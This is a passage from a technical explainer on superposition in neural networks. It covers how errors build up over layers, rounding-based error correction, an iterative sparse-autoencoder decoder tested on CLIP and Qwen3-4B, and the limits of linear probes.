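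These are all designed networks, and it is less clear what training produces. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their method, which assigns a set of neurons to each output, in small trained networks. Two papers disagree about another test case, in which 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. A month later, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found that a network trained on the fourth power of the error, instead of its square, seems to compute all 100 functions. Each feature uses a small set of neurons. Given these sets, a description with only three numbers recovers most of the network's performance.

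The choice of loss probably matters because higher powers penalize large errors more. One error of size 1 adds as much loss as four errors of size ½ under the squared loss, but as much as 16 under the fourth power. Higher powers therefore favor computing all the features with small errors over computing half of them perfectly and ignoring the rest.

### How errors build up over layers

The lemma covers one map applied to a fixed list of points. If ten independent random projections are applied in sequence and each preserves squared distances to within 10%, together they may stretch a squared distance by a factor of up to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The lemma also doesn't cover the activation functions between the maps. A ReLU never increases distances, but it can reduce them to zero, because it sends all vectors without positive entries to the same point.

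Errors can compound when a network computes with stored features. For binary features x and y, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes their AND, but if the readings of x and y are each off by ε, the result can be off by 2ε. In a chain of ANDs, an error of 0.001 could double at every layer and exceed 0.5 after nine layers, even without new interference.

For on/off features, a network can remove small errors by rounding. The function 3 × ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3 × ReLU(x − ⅔) turns every reading below ⅓ into 0 and every reading above ⅔ into 1. Rounding doesn't work for features whose strength matters, because a reading of 0.2 could be an error or a weakly active feature.

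Hänni and colleagues build a layer that reads each feature, writes it to a random set of neurons with random signs, and rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounding removes interference between features. Some interference returns when the next layer reads the features, but it is small enough for the process to be repeated. A network of width d that alternates these layers with layers that compute ANDs can compute with about d^1.5 features for any number of steps polynomial in n. Among inputs that keep few features active at every step, it fails on only a negligible fraction.

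The saving appears only at very large sizes. In the proof, each feature uses about √(d/k) neurons. With four active features out of a million, I estimate from the size of the random errors that the network needs about 650,000 neurons to keep every neuron within ⅓ of its correct value on most inputs. For a billion features, the same estimate gives about 78 million.

Adler and Shavit get close to d² features with a constant number of active features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this to thresholding after every stage, which removes the error completely instead of only reducing it. Adler and Shavit also use only about ln n neurons per feature, which helps because each neuron collects reading errors from fewer features. But two features that share a neuron then overlap by about 1/ln n, much more than 1/√d, so fewer features can be active at once.

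Hänni and colleagues cite what they consider weak evidence of error correction in a real model. In experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel, small changes to GPT-2's activations hardly affected its output, as one would expect if later layers removed small errors.

### An iterative decoder

Vompa tested whether a nonlinear readout recovers more from trained models. Vompa started with a sparse autoencoder that computes all its readings in one step and keeps the k largest. The modified version then subtracts the reconstruction from the activations, reads the remainder with the same directions, adds a multiple of these new readings to the previous values, and again keeps the k largest. It repeats these steps a fixed number of times.

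The triangle shows how this helps when feature 1 is active at full strength and feature 2 at half strength, the case in which a linear readout misses feature 2. The calculation in the table keeps the two largest values, sets negative values to 0 and adds the new readings at full size.

| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 correction | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
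| After 2 corrections | 0.94 | 0.375 | 0 |
| After 3 corrections | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0 |
| True values | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Once the decoder has subtracted most of feature 1, its interference no longer hides feature 2.

Vompa compared this decoder with the one-step version and with matching pursuit, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next. The tests used activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active features allowed per input. The table gives the share of variance each reconstruction explained and how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

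| Decoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, rise in loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| 4 corrections | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| 8 corrections | 75.8% | 0.023 | 99.89% | 0.125 |
| 16 corrections | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

Four corrections halved the rise in loss on CLIP but made almost no difference on Qwen3-4B, where further corrections made the result worse. Matching pursuit cut the rise on Qwen3-4B by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large values in the language model's activations, which matching pursuit can remove first. These values may also be why all the decoders explain almost 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B even though their effects on the loss differ widely.

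### Features that linear tools might miss

Vompa argues that language models may store features too densely for linear tools to read, since other researchers have proved that transformers can carry out iterative decoding. But Vompa calls the link between the theory and language models speculative.

The main objection is that the model itself reads with inner products, so a layer can't select a feature in one step if no probe can read it. Full iterative decoding would also need a lot of memory, because the decoder has to keep a value for every feature between steps. In a model of width 4,096, an MLP block with four times as many neurons has only 16,384 probes, far too few for a million features.

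But a model could decode a small group of features over two or three layers, as in the triangle. A linear probe at the first of these layers would miss the weaker feature, but a probe at a later layer could find it. So a linear probe's failure to find a feature at one layer is poor evidence that the model doesn't store it there.

The result for matching pursuit shows that one-step autoencoders lose information that matters for Qwen3-4B's predictions. However, each autoencoder learned its own directions, so the improvement could come from better directions as well as better decoding. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of features. Their experiments, which include the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, suggest that the learned directions are the main problem. If so, a better decoder would help little without better directions. None of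 these experiments has found a feature that a language model uses but that linear probes cannot read at any layer.
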